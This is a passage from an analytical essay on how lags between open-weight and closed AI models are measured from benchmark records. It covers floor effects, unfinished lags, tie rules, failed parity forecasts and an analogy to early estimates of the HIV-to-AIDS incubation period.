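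Missing leader dates do not affect the series from May 2024 on. The general rule in the previous section gives a similar answer, but the scores here allow a more direct test. Every Chinese record from DeepSeek-V2 on scores at least as high as GPT-4, so none needs a leader date from before GPT-4. Readers can apply the same test to any record by finding the first leader model whose date and score are both reliable, and trusting the lags from the day the follower matches it.

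### Scores near the floor of an index

An old model with a known date and score can still be hard to rank if its score is close to the index's minimum. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (Yaroslav Bulatov, writing as yaroslavvb, 2026) charts the lag of open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Of the 324 open models Bulatov tracked up to 17 June 2026, 23 count as record holders. For each one, he measures the lag from the first closed model that scored at least as high.

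The chart uses one version of the index, v4.1, for models of every date. This avoids the drops in score that occur when Artificial Analysis replaces its tests. But v4.1's tests were meant to challenge the models of 2026, so the models of 2023 all score low, and yaroslavvb warns that their order is noisy.

He also excludes Solar Mini by hand. It had the highest index score of any open model when it appeared in early 2024, but v4.1 ranks it above Mixtral 8x7B, Llama-2-70B and Qwen-72B, which were stronger models from the same period. He concludes that Solar Mini was not the leading open model at its release.

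Such errors matter more in a record series than in an ordinary average, because the series always takes the highest score so far. If a follower model's score is too high, the follower seems to reach that level too early and the lag looks too short. The false record also keeps later models that were better but scored slightly lower out of the series. If a closed model's score is too high, the leader's date is too early and the lag looks too long.

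Excluding Solar Mini was justified, but exclusion corrects only the errors that somebody notices. The chart's notes mention no similar exclusion of a closed model, though one overrated closed model could lengthen several lags. Anyone who excludes models this way should publish the series both with and without them.

The problem may also extend beyond 2023. The longest lag in the chart is 9.8 months, for DeepSeek-V3, which matched Claude 3 Opus in December 2024. yaroslavvb says the lag peaked there and then narrowed to 2 to 3.5 months. On the ECI, DeepSeek-V3 scores ten points above Claude 3 Opus, and its lag in the table above is only 3.4 months. Part of this difference comes from a later version of DeepSeek-V3 that shares the same ECI score. But Epoch AI's open–closed table scores the December version separately, and that version is still more than five points ahead of Claude 3 Opus. The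 two indices use different tests and neither is clearly right, so the peak is weak evidence that open models were falling behind in 2024.

Early models score close together in the data that Epoch AI collected for a study of models small enough to run on a gaming computer. On an older version of the Intelligence Index, Mistral 7B has 1 point, Qwen-14B has 2, Claude 2 has 11 and Claude 2.1 has 12, while GPT-5 has 69. Among the closed models with a score, Claude 2 was the first to reach 11 points, in July 2023, and Claude 2.1 was the first to reach 12, in November, so a one-point difference moves the leader's date by 4.3 months. GPT-4 has no score on this version of the index in Epoch AI's data, so a lag series built from these scores would start with the wrong leader.

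Individual benchmarks have the same problem. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four answer choices each, guessing gives about 25%. Mistral 7B scores 18%, which shows only that the test was too hard for it. Claude 2 scores 35% and the June version of GPT-4 scores 31%, although GPT-4 ranks higher on the ECI.

Later versions of the Intelligence Index will probably make early models even harder to rank. AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, makes up 15% of v5.0.1. Artificial Analysis converts its ratings to a fixed scale on which any rating of 500 or lower becomes zero, so two weak models with very different ratings can both score zero. Another 5% of the index rewards models for not making up answers. A weak model that often declines to answer could score points there and almost nothing elsewhere, and those points could decide its rank among the lowest-scoring models.

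### Easier tests and self-reported scores

The ECI largely avoids the floor by including easier tests. Epoch AI added older benchmarks to widen the range of difficulty, which makes its estimates more precise. Models from 2023 score in the middle of the range on many of these tests. Epoch AI requires four scores before it gives a model an ECI value, and now only scores between 10% and 90% after adjusting for guessing count toward the four, so a model with only floor-level scores is excluded.

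The scores on the older benchmarks come mostly from the companies that made the models. Epoch AI lists 14 benchmarks with developer-reported scores, including MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Developers can choose which results to publish, and Epoch AI notes that their figures tend to be slightly higher than those of outside testers. Ho and colleagues also use scores from Epoch AI's own tests, which they describe as having a consistent set-up and many models in common. Those tests and independent leaderboards reduce the effect of selective reporting, but they help least with early models that few outsiders tested.

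The effect of inflated scores on a lag depends on which group's scores are inflated more. If both groups' reported scores are two points too high, the order of the models doesn't change, but if only the follower's are, the follower appears to catch up earlier than it did. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively, so the measured gap between open and closed models may be too small. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the same bias could affect the US–China series.

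Some index scores are estimates rather than test results. According to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*, a model's page at Artificial Analysis can show an estimate until an independent evaluation is ready, and his own gallery copies that estimate. A lag series that uses estimates should mark them, because an estimated score can set a record just as a measured one can.

### Are rough early values better than none?

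The case for keeping early values is strongest where the leader's best score stays flat. In the US–China table, no American model beats GPT-4's March 2023 score until Claude 3 Opus at the end of February 2024. An error of three points in either direction in a Chinese model's score from this period would often not change which American model reached that score first. Qwen-14B's lag from GPT-4, for example, would still be 6.5 months. Early scores can therefore support a lower bound even when they are too rough to rank similar models.

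Early values are also needed to measure how fast the frontier moved. Epoch AI could not have found the April 2024 acceleration on the ECI without earlier scores. A fitted trend uses many models, so random errors in their scores partly cancel. The finding also has some outside support, because the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR, began to grow faster in October 2024.

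Averaging does less to reduce errors in a lag, because each lag depends on two particular models. Random errors in their scores can move a crossing to a different release, often months away. A missing leader model is worse, because including more Chinese models from 2023 in the average would not correct the error.

The early values are worth keeping if they are clearly marked as lower bounds. An entry of "at least 6.5 months" for Qwen-14B is correct whether or not GPT-3.5 was the first to reach that level, provided that no earlier Chinese model had reached it. Printing the lag as exactly "6.5 months" is probably wrong. Omitting it would be safer than printing it as exact, but would discard the evidence that Chinese models were already more than half a year behind in 2023.

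More testing could improve some of these bounds. Epoch AI hopes to extend its coverage to pre-2023 models. A reliable score for text-davinci-003 would show whether an American model had reached Qwen-14B's level by November 2022, and so whether the lag was at least ten months.

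## Published lag series at their late end

At the late end of a record, the missing dates are the follower's, because closed models have crossed thresholds that no open-weight model has reached yet. Some analysts leave these unfinished lags out of the average, while others include the time elapsed so far, which grows until an open-weight model crosses the threshold. The choice can change the published average by several months.

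### Seventeen benchmarks, with the open lags left out

*How far behind are open models?*, from May 2026, takes about 110 lags from 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. Testers don't publish the questions of a private benchmark, so developers can't easily train on them. The analysts group the lags by follower date and draw one smoothed trend curve for the public benchmarks and one for the private ones.

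In May 2026 the curves showed a lag of 8–10 months on the private benchmarks and 4–6 months on the public ones. Ihle (2026), who runs the private benchmark WeirdML, called the private gap almost twice the public one. Both curves are lowest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and have risen since. The two groups share no benchmarks, so the rise in both curves is some evidence that it is real. The analysts suspect that developers of open models train towards the public tests, and they speculate that the lag on real work is longer than even the private figure.

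The lag figure for private benchmarks may be too high. OpenAI paid for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems. For the two ARC-AGI benchmarks, testers send the questions to closed models through the developers' own services, but run open models on outside hosts. If either arrangement helped closed models, they would cross thresholds too early and the lags would look too long. WeirdML, SimpleBench and METR's time horizons are the only private benchmarks that passed the study's audit without reservation.

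Limiting the followers to Chinese models makes little difference from July 2024 on, when Meta released Llama 3.1. Before that, the Chinese lag is notably longer.

### The case for and against the follower's date

The study leaves its "open pending" arrows out of the curves, and the analysts argue that this does not bias the current figure. Each lag counts towards the day it closes, and an open lag has not closed yet, so leaving it out does not change the figure for May 2026. If lags were grouped by leader date instead, leaving out the open ones would produce the false narrowing seen in the constructed record.

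The argument is correct because later releases add new points at later dates but can't change lags that have already closed. So missing follower dates can't have caused the rise since January 2025.

However, the average goes out of date when the follower stalls. No lags close during a stall, so no new ones enter the data and the curve stays where it was. Suppose the leader improves steadily, and every six months the follower releases a model that matches the leader's level of three months earlier. Each release closes the lags that the leader opened three to nine months before, and these average six months. Then one release comes six months late. In the table, "lag today" is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level.

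| Moment | Lag at latest release | Average of lags closed by that release | Lag today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after a release on schedule | 3 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| Six months later, when the next release is due | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| Twelve months later, just before the late release | 3 months | 6 months | 15 months |
| Just after the late release | 3 months | 9 months | 3 months |

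While the follower stalls, the average of closed lags stays at six months, but the current lag grows to fifteen. When the late release arrives, the average rises to nine months, even though the follower is now back to three months behind.

If releases follow a regular schedule, the current lag varies between three and nine months and also averages six. The average of closed lags therefore summarizes a whole release cycle fairly well but is a poor guide to the lag on any particular day. *How far behind are open models?* concludes from its private figure that the best open models now match the best closed models of 8–10 months ago. This overstates the lag just after a strong release.

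A reader of the study questioned its ARC-AGI-2 data point for Kimi K2.5, a January 2026 model, which showed a lag of about ten months on that puzzle benchmark. The reader objected that Grok 4, which had beaten Kimi K2.5 on the test, dated only from July 2025. The reply acknowledged that Kimi K2.5 was less than ten months behind, but said it had closed a lag of about ten months, which had to be counted somewhere.

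Late testing can also change the figure for a past month. According to the same reader, the last official ARC-AGI-2 result for a Chinese model was Kimi K2.5's. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had measured DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 46%, but the analysts were reluctant to use a score from a different test set-up. They agreed that a similar official score would add lags of about five months behind the closed models of November 2025, and eight to nine months behind an older closed model. These lags would all count towards April 2026, when DeepSeek released the model.

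Follower dates are also less useful because they don't show when open models will match today's best closed model, which is what people usually want to know. The analysts acknowledge this, but they chose a question they could already answer with the data. That choice is sound for describing the state of open models now, provided that the analyst also shows how long the unfinished lags have been running.

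### Lag at release and lag today

Raschka gives the lag at release and the lag on 3 December for the leading open-weight models. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because Kimi's score had not changed and no better open-weight model had come out in the 29 days since. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it was released on 1 December and 177 days behind on 3 December.

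A lag measured at release is taken when the follower is closest to the leader. Raschka's examples range from 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro to 175 for Ergo, with Llama 3.1 405B at 71 and Kimi K3 at 95. The lag today also includes the time since the last good release, so it is the better figure for planning around what open-weight models can do on an ordinary day.

Neither figure shows how long the follower will take to match the leader's newest model. On Raschka's index, Claude Fable 5.2 had 368 points on 3 December and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337. The follower had not yet reached 368 points, so the lag at that score could end up much longer or shorter than 93 days. yaroslavvb gives a similar warning about the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which matched GPT-5.4 in June 2026, after 3.4 months, when Claude Fable 5 was already well ahead of both.

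The choice of index matters at least as much. In Epoch AI's table from mid-2026, GLM-5.2 has 152.72 points on the ECI, well short of GPT-5.4's 156.22. Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, is the first closed model in the table to reach GLM-5.2's level. GLM-5.2's lag at release is therefore 6.9 months, twice yaroslavvb's figure for the same model on the same day.

### Epoch AI's two estimates

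Epoch AI has estimated the lag between open-weight and closed models twice on the ECI, and each time it treated lags that had not yet ended differently. In October 2025, it measured the horizontal distance between the two record series at every score where it could draw a line between them. The average was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. It excluded scores that only closed models had reached.

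The best open-weight model with an ECI value was the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, at 139.63 points, while GPT-5 had 150. If we treat R1 as level with o1, which was less than a point ahead, about nine points of the closed record had no open-weight counterpart. When Epoch AI published the estimate on 30 October, closed models had been at o3's level for 6.5 months, at Gemini 2.5 Pro's for 4.8 and at GPT-5's for 2.8. Weighted by the number of points each covers, these unfinished lags had already run for 4.6 months on average.

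That seems to show that 3.5 months was too short, but many of the lags counted as open had probably already ended. Epoch AI warned at the time that it had too few results to score several newer open-weight models, and that the current gap probably looked larger than it was. One unscored model was the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B, released on 25 July 2025. It has 145.81 points in Epoch AI's table of May 2026, three more than o1 and 1.5 fewer than o3. The first closed model to reach its level was o3, 100 days earlier. Open-weight models had therefore caught up to that level in July, after a lag of about 3.3 months, but the October data did not show it.

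An open lag is therefore a lower bound only if testers have scored the follower's best models. If they haven't, recording the lag as "at least 6.5 months" can be a worse mistake than leaving it out.

For its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model so far on each day from 1 January to 28 May and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The time between that date and the day in question averaged four months.

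This method accounts for stalls, because the lag grows by a day for every day without a better open-weight model. Going by point scores alone, the lag behind GPT-5's release was 5.7 months when Kimi K2.5 came out on 27 January, and it had grown to 8.0 months by 6 April, the day before the higher-scoring GLM-5.1 appeared. A follower-date chart would show only the lags that Kimi K2.5 had closed in January.

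The average lag depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI refitted the ECI many times on resampled benchmark scores, and counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these fits. This rule gives an average of four months, but the average would be six if the open-weight model's estimated score had to be strictly higher. Noisier scores make it easier for a model with a lower estimated score to pass the 5% test, so the lag looks shorter. Reports should give both figures, as Epoch AI does.

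Epoch AI describes the May figure as slightly larger than the October one, but this is weak evidence that open-weight models have fallen further behind. The May figure of four months is well inside the October interval. The October average weights each ECI point equally and leaves out open lags, while the May average weights each day equally and includes the current wait. The tie rule's two-month effect is also much larger than the half-month difference between the estimates.

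Epoch AI's later results for particular skills show longer lags. Its *Open-weight models* lists a lag of 6–7 months in cybersecurity, in a result from October 2026, and about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly, in a result from September.

### Following open lags until they close

The o3 lag is a good test of a lower bound. In Epoch AI's US–China comparison, the lag was at least eight months, and Kimi K2.5 then closed it after at most 9.4 months. The mid-2026 ECI table also has Kimi K2.5 ahead of o3, by 1.3 points.

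But under the one-point tolerance of the US–China comparison, the earlier minimum lag of eight months was too high. In the original table, DeepSeek-V3.2, from 1 December 2025, was more than two points behind o3. By May 2026, Epoch AI had re-estimated both scores, and the difference was 0.81 points. DeepSeek-V3.2 therefore counts as having caught up after at most 7.5 months.

| Scores used | DeepSeek-V3.2 | o3 | Lag if scores within a point are equal | Lag if the follower must score higher |
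|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China comparison, data to 17 December 2025 | 144.60 | 146.76 | At least 8.0 months | At least 8.0 months |
| Open–closed comparison, May 2026 | 146.46 | 147.27 | At most 7.5 months | At most 9.4 months |

The one-point rule nearly shortened the lag again. In Epoch AI's mid-2026 table, Kimi K2 Thinking, dated 6 November 2025, is 1.02 points behind o3. If it had scored 0.02 points higher, the lag would have been at most 6.7 months.

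New results for other models can't invalidate a lower bound on a lag measured on a single benchmark with fixed scores. On an index that analysts re-estimate, the bound holds only for one version of the scores and one rule for ties, so the version and the rule should be published with it.

The lag behind o1 on WeirdML stayed open for longer. DeepSeek-R1 matched o1-preview on several benchmarks in January 2025, but neither it nor its May 2025 update caught up with closed reasoning models on WeirdML. The Chinese models of that summer only roughly equalled DeepSeek. The lag was still open eleven months after o1-preview's release in September 2024.

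Such a bound is hard to compare with earlier lags. Llama 3.1 405B took about 13 months to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, counted from GPT-4's June 2023 version. *WeirdML* leaves out older models because most could not take in enough text to do the tasks. A lag that has run for 11 months may still end before 13, so the bound ruled out a halving but not a small decrease.

The lag behind o1 closed sooner on the ECI, where the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B passed o1 on 25 July 2025, 7.2 months after the version of o1 that Epoch AI tested. Single benchmarks can differ this much from an average of many. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, also lists WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2 as tests on which open-weight models are very far behind. A closing date on the ECI therefore can't be used as the closing date on WeirdML. Without a dated WeirdML crossing, the correct entry is "at least 11 months, as of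 August 2025".

The WeirdML case also suggests that part of the rise since January 2025 in *How far behind are open models?* may come from a jump that closed models made in September 2024. In a follower-date chart, R1 adds points only for the lags it closed. The lag it failed to close appears when a later model closes it, as a point of more than 11 months in the second half of 2025 or after.

### Catch-up times by era

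The strongest claim that the lag is shrinking comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents. They give each era its own benchmarks and measure how long open models took to match the era's first closed leader. They find that this time halves with each era.

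The table lists the lags described in the published series. The 17-month lag for GPT-3.5 Turbo starts in March 2023, when OpenAI first sold access to it, and the lag for GPT-4o is the time between the two release dates.

| Era | Closed model | Open model that matched it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | About 17 months |
| Early scaling | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 7.5 months |
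| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months |
| Agents | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |

The halving depends on measuring the lag of only the first leader in each era. GPT-4o, the last leader of the early era, had a shorter lag than o1-preview, the first leader of the next. When all five lags are put in order, the lag falls sharply once, stays about level until 2025 and then falls again by a few months. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the agent benchmarks, and its lag of six months is about 70% of the reasoning era's 8.5 months, rather than half.

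The article also gives no closing time for o3, which led later in the reasoning era. Chinese models took up to 7.5 or 9.4 months to match o3 on the ECI, depending on the tie rule, so including o3 would probably not have made that era's lag look much shorter.

No closed lag from the newest era could be longer than 8.9 months either, because Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and the article came out on 21 August 2026. The previous era's figure was 8.5 months. A much longer lag could have appeared only as "still open", so it could not have been included in a trend of catch-up times.

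The two lags for the agent era are nevertheless real observations. Both closed well below the ceiling, and no first leader is missing from the comparison. Cloutier and colleagues also report that Kimi K3, from July 2026, may score higher than Claude Fable 5, which was then less than two months old. The lags they did not time were not all long, at least on their benchmarks.

However, Raschka's index gives Kimi K3 a lag of 95 days, and Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work. They warn that developers can train models to do well on public benchmarks, which would shorten measured lags even if every date were known.

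Changing benchmarks between eras creates a further difficulty. Once the leader nears the top of a test, it can't extend its lead, so every lag on that test eventually closes. RedMonk (2026) deliberately includes such saturated benchmarks to show how open models caught up in the past. On the school mathematics test GSM8K, DeepSeek had effectively matched Claude Sonnet's score of about 96% by late 2024. That lag is permanently closed, but by then o1-preview had already moved the frontier to harder problems, where a new lag had begun.

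Closed laboratories have also been releasing leading models more often. Cloutier and colleagues found that the average interval between releases fell from 213 days in the early era to 120 in the reasoning era and 51 in the agent era. At the agent-era rate, about five leading models would have come out between Opus 4.5 and the article, which gives closing times for two of them. A fuller version would list every leading model with its release date and either its closing date or how many months its lag had been open by 21 August 2026.

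## Forecasts drawn from lag series, compared with what happened

By June 2026, the lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index had been shrinking for about two years. Dborin (2026), a founder of the AI company Doubleword, extended the trend in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*. Dborin measured the lag in much the same way as yaroslavvb, and a line of best fit reached zero around 3 December 2026. A lag of zero would mean that an open-weight model had matched the best closed one.

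Dborin doubted the result. Across 18 measures from Artificial Analysis, the average lag stayed almost flat at just under five months throughout the period. The lag on the coding index had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while most other lags had grown moderately. The same publisher's data therefore supported two different forecasts for December, parity and a five-month lag.

### The lag on the forecast date

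On 3 December, Raschka found a lag of 93 days, or 3.1 months, for Kimi K3.1 Pro. He used the Progress Index and Dborin used the Intelligence Index, so the comparison is close but not exact.

An exact test would need new measurements, because Artificial Analysis revised the Intelligence Index seven times between v4.1 (the June 2026 version) and v5.0.1 in November. It kept only one test from v4.1, the knowledge test AA-Omniscience, which it updated. It removed the others or replaced them with newer versions.

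An October score does give a lower bound for the lag on the original index. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that on 23 October Kimi K3.1 Pro had 55 points, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 with 58. Opus 5.5 was already out, so the lag on that version of the index was at least 41 days by 3 December, unless a better open-weight model had appeared. The lag may have been shorter than 93 days, because Claude Fable 5.1, the model from which Raschka counts, scored only 53. The line's prediction was probably closer on its own index, but still wrong.

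A forecast of no change would have been more accurate. The latest lag in yaroslavvb's chart of the same index was 3.4 months in June, only 0.3 months more than Raschka's figure for December. The flat average of 18 measures was almost two months too long. In a June talk recorded in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, George Cameron, a co-founder of Artificial Analysis, said that open-weight models had stayed roughly three to nine months behind since mid-2023 and expected this to continue. The December figure is just inside that range, but on 4 November, when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, the lag was below it at 2.1 months. One day's figure isn't enough to rank these forecasts precisely, but it does rule out parity on Raschka's index.

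### The choice of start and end points

The date when a line reaches zero depends heavily on where the line begins and ends. The table shows this with lines drawn through just two points each, using lags from yaroslavvb for the Intelligence Index and from Raschka for the Progress Index. These lines are cruder than Dborin's fit.

| Index | First point | Last point | Line reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
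| Intelligence Index v4.1 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024: 9.8 months | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, April 2026: 2.2 months | September 2026 |
| Intelligence Index v4.1 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024: 9.8 months | GLM-5.2, June 2026: 3.4 months | March 2027 |
| Progress Index | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025: 130 days | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026: 64 days | July 2028 |
| Progress Index | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024: 71 days | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026: 64 days | 2047 |

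On the Progress Index, moving the start of the trend line back by six months delays the forecast date of parity by 19 years. Llama 3.1 405B was already close behind the closed models of its day, so a line that starts there hardly falls. A line that starts at the peak of a series will slope downward even if the lag is only returning to its usual level.

The first point on the Intelligence Index is also uncertain, because DeepSeek-V3's lag is only 3.4 months on the ECI. If the 3.4-month figure were correct, the line from there to GLM-5.2 would be flat and never reach zero.

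Recent data points can also change when the index is revised. In Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), published in April, Kimi K2.6 scores 54 on v4.0 of the index and GPT-5.5 scores 60. On v4.1 they score 43 and 55, so the gap doubled although neither model changed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released the same week as Kimi K2.6, scored two points below it on v4.0 and one point above it on v4.1. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the shortest lag in yaroslavvb's chart, 2.2 months, so that lag depends on the index version.

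### The part played by coding

Coding probably accounts for much of the decline. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave coding tests 24% of the weight in v4.1. Dborin's coding lag fell by 13 or 14 months, and 24% of that is a little over three months. That is about half of the fall in yaroslavvb's chart, from 9.8 months to 3.4. The calculation is rough because lags don't average the way scores do. A test has more influence on the index's lag when closed models are improving on it quickly.

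By June the coding lag was down to one or two months, so it could fall by at most two more before reaching zero. On the same rough calculation, that would reduce the index's lag by only half a month. Any further decline would have had to come from the other tests, and the lag was growing on most of them.

Scores can be far apart even when the coding lag is short. In April, Artificial Analysis found that the three leading open-weight models scored 43–46% on Terminal-Bench Hard, a test of coding and terminal use, while GPT-5.5 scored 61%.

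The average of 18 measures has its own weaknesses. The list Doubleword published with the post includes the Intelligence Index and three narrower indices, which overlap with the 14 individual tests. It also includes MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025, which Artificial Analysis dropped from the index in January 2026. If testers stop running new models on a benchmark, its open-weight record stops changing and the calculated lag grows by a month every month. This may explain some of the growth in the other lags.

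### Why the lag need not reach zero

A lag can fall from ten months to three because open-weight developers release models more often or copy new methods sooner. Neither change takes the lag to zero, because an open-weight developer would have to match the newest closed model, and closed developers keep releasing new ones. A straight-line forecast still continues the decline to zero at the same rate, and after that date it shows open-weight models further and further ahead.

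Cloutier and colleagues describe how earlier gaps closed and reopened. Mixtral 8x7B brought open models closer to GPT-4 in December 2023, but then GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o pulled ahead. A year later, DeepSeek-V3 scored 94.1 on their combined measure for the early era, against 95.5 for GPT-4o. Extrapolating from the narrowing gap would have predicted that it would close soon afterwards, but o1-preview was already out.

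Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) disputes the popular prediction that open models will catch up completely, arguing that they won't keep up in every area. An index can still show parity if it tests only the areas where they keep up. Parity on the Intelligence Index could therefore have happened, but a fitted line gives little reason to expect it on a particular date.

### How much censoring explains

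Missing dates explain almost none of the error in Dborin's forecast. The forecast was too early, and correcting for missing leader dates would make it earlier still, by lengthening the early lags and so making the decline steeper. If the first point of the line to GLM-5.2 were 12 months instead of 9.8, the line would reach zero in January 2027 instead of March. Both dates are known for DeepSeek-V3's long lag, and the doubt about it comes from the scores.

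At the late end of the series, Dborin's method leaves out every level that only closed models have reached. On 17 June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the best score. It was released on 9 June, so the lag at its level had been open for eight days. The lag at GPT-5.5's level had been open for at least 48 days, since that model was already out on 30 April. Both lower bounds are consistent with a falling lag, and adding them to the data in June would hardly have moved the line.

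These open lags would later have been a useful check on the forecast. If the line stood at yaroslavvb's 3.4 months on 17 June and fell to zero on 3 December, an open-weight model had to reach Fable 5's level by about 15 August, 67 days after Fable 5's release, for the forecast to stay on course. Kimi K3 did not do so in July. Its lag of 95 days on Raschka's index means it had matched a closed model from the spring. Anyone following the open lag could have suspected by late August that the line was wrong.

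The first model in Raschka's comparison to pass Fable 5's level was Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November. The lag for Fable 5's level was at most 148 days, or 4.9 months, since a model he didn't list may have passed it earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro's published lag at release is 64 days, because a lag measured back from a strong release is the shortest of the lags that release closes. Dborin's method also picks out the shortest lag. Even if the lag at release had shrunk to zero, older levels could still have taken months to match.

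### Forecasts for laptops and gaming computers

Two other forecasts from mid-2026 concern models small enough to run at home, and neither has come due. In *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, Pateder assumes that open-weight models of any size trail closed ones by about four months on benchmarks, then forecasts when models of each capability level will fit on computers with different amounts of memory, including an ordinary laptop.

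The four-month assumption has already had a fair test. Artificial Analysis calls Fable 5 the first public model of the Mythos class. Four months after Fable 5's release was 9 October 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed its level on the Progress Index by 4 November. The assumption was therefore too short by less than a month, if at all. Epoch AI's stricter rule for catching up gives a lag of six months, which would move the date to December. These differences matter little to a forecast for 2029. Pateder's adjustment is much larger, because he expects models to match each other in real work 6 to 12 months after they match on benchmarks.

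The step from large open-weight models to small ones is less certain. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best models that could run on a single high-end gaming graphics card trailed the frontier by 6 to 12 months. Its data also include lags that were still open when the record ended on 6 August 2025. For each test, the table gives the last lag that a small model had closed and the next level up.

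| Test | Best small open model | Last closed lag | Next level, still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, older version | Qwen3-30B-A3B: 53 | 5.9 months | o3-mini's 55: at least 6.2 months |
| GPQA Diamond | EXAONE 4.0 32B: 74% | 7.3 months | o1's 75%: at least 8.0 months |
| MMLU-Pro | EXAONE 4.0 32B: 82% | 7.3 months | o1's 84%: at least 8.0 months |
| LMArena, based on users' votes | Qwen3-30B-A3B: 1,382 | 7.8 months | o1's 1,398: at least 8.0 months |

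The open lags were all longer than the most recently closed lags, but within Epoch AI's range. Applied to Fable 5, that range gives a date between December 2026 and June 2027 for a gaming card. Pateder's forecast of 2029 is at least 31 months after Fable 5's release, so counting the open lags as lower bounds doesn't change it. A later date is reasonable for a cheap laptop because it will usually need a smaller model than a gaming card does, and Epoch AI considers benchmark tuning more likely for small models.

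In the other forecast, reported by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman expects a model as capable as GLM-5.2 to run on one 32 GB gaming card by late 2027. Osman calls this conservative. Including GLM-5.2's own lag of 3.4 months, the forecast allows about 21 months between the first closed model at that level and one that runs on the card. This is much longer than Epoch AI's 12 months, and none of the bounds in the table implies a later date.

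Some writers measure local models by growth in their scores rather than by lags. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) finds that the best open model for a 128 GB laptop rose from 10 to 47 points on the Intelligence Index between May 2024 and May 2026, doubling every 10.7 months. At that rate it would reach the maximum of 100 by about May 2027, regardless of what closed models did. The doubling time describes the past two years, but it can't be used to predict when local models will gain a capability that the index measures poorly near its top.

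Epoch AI's data on small models can't rule out a much longer lag either. The data cover just under 26 months, from June 2023 to August 2025, so a 21-month lag could appear as closed only if the leader reached the level in the first five months, when scores were sparse and near the bottom of the scale.

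## What other sciences found when they averaged incomplete records

In the 1980s, medical researchers tried to measure the time from HIV infection to AIDS using records that covered a shorter period than many of the delays. Epidemiologists and environmental chemists have also averaged incomplete records. In these fields, later data or made-up examples with a known answer show how large the errors can be.

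### From HIV infection to AIDS

Early estimates of the time from HIV infection to AIDS relied on patients infected by blood transfusion, because they usually know when they were infected and most other people with HIV don't. In the American cases that Peterman described in 1985, the time from transfusion to diagnosis ranged from 4 to 84 months. But these cases included only people who already had AIDS. A patient who received infected blood in 1980 and fell ill in 1990 could not be among them, and nobody knew how many such patients there were.

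Later studies followed people from infection onwards. NATAP's *Age at Time of Seroconversion Reported to be Key Prognostic Factor* (2000) summarizes a joint analysis of 38 such studies, covering 13,030 people whose infection dates could be estimated reliably. Before modern combination therapy, the median time from infection to AIDS was 11.0 years for people infected at ages 15–24, 9.8 at 25–34, 8.6 at 35–44, 7.7 at 45–54, 6.3 at 55–64 and 5.0 at 65 or older. The longest delay in Peterman's list, seven years, was shorter than the median for every age group under 55.

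A short calculation shows how far off a simple average of diagnosed patients could be. While infections grow exponentially at rate r, the e^(−rτ) weighting described earlier applies to the people diagnosed so far. If the true delays follow a gamma curve, a common choice for waiting times, with mean m and variance v, then

observed mean = m / (1 + r × v / m)

In *AIDS*, a study of the risk to insurers, Panjer (1989) uses a mean incubation period of 8.23 years for adults, with a standard deviation of 3.66 years. He estimates that American infections grew at a rate of 0.62 a year, doubling about every 13 months. With these figures, the observed mean is 4.1 years, half the true mean, even if every date in the record is correct.

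Researchers estimating the mean incubation period of AIDS knew that they had to correct for the missing patients, but their corrected estimates differed. Panjer reports that Lui and colleagues estimated 4.5 years, and that critics objected because the Lui method did not account for how the sample was selected. Rees fitted a bell curve and estimated 15 years. Medley, Anderson and Cox (1987), in *Incubation period of AIDS in patients infected via blood transfusion*, estimated 1.97 years for children under five, 8.23 for people aged 5–59 and 5.50 for those aged 60 or over. All three studies used overlapping American data.

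The medians that Medley and colleagues estimated, 7.97 years for the middle group and 5.44 for the oldest, are close to later estimates based on longer follow-up. Some of this agreement was probably luck. Panjer notes that the standard errors of the medians were large, and that Kalbfleisch and Lawless judged the estimates unreliable because the same data had to be used to estimate the infection rate as well. The differences between subgroups were even less reliable. Panjer quotes means of 8.8 years for women and 5.6 for men, but in a fuller analysis in 1988 Medley, Billard and Cox found no statistically significant effect of sex.

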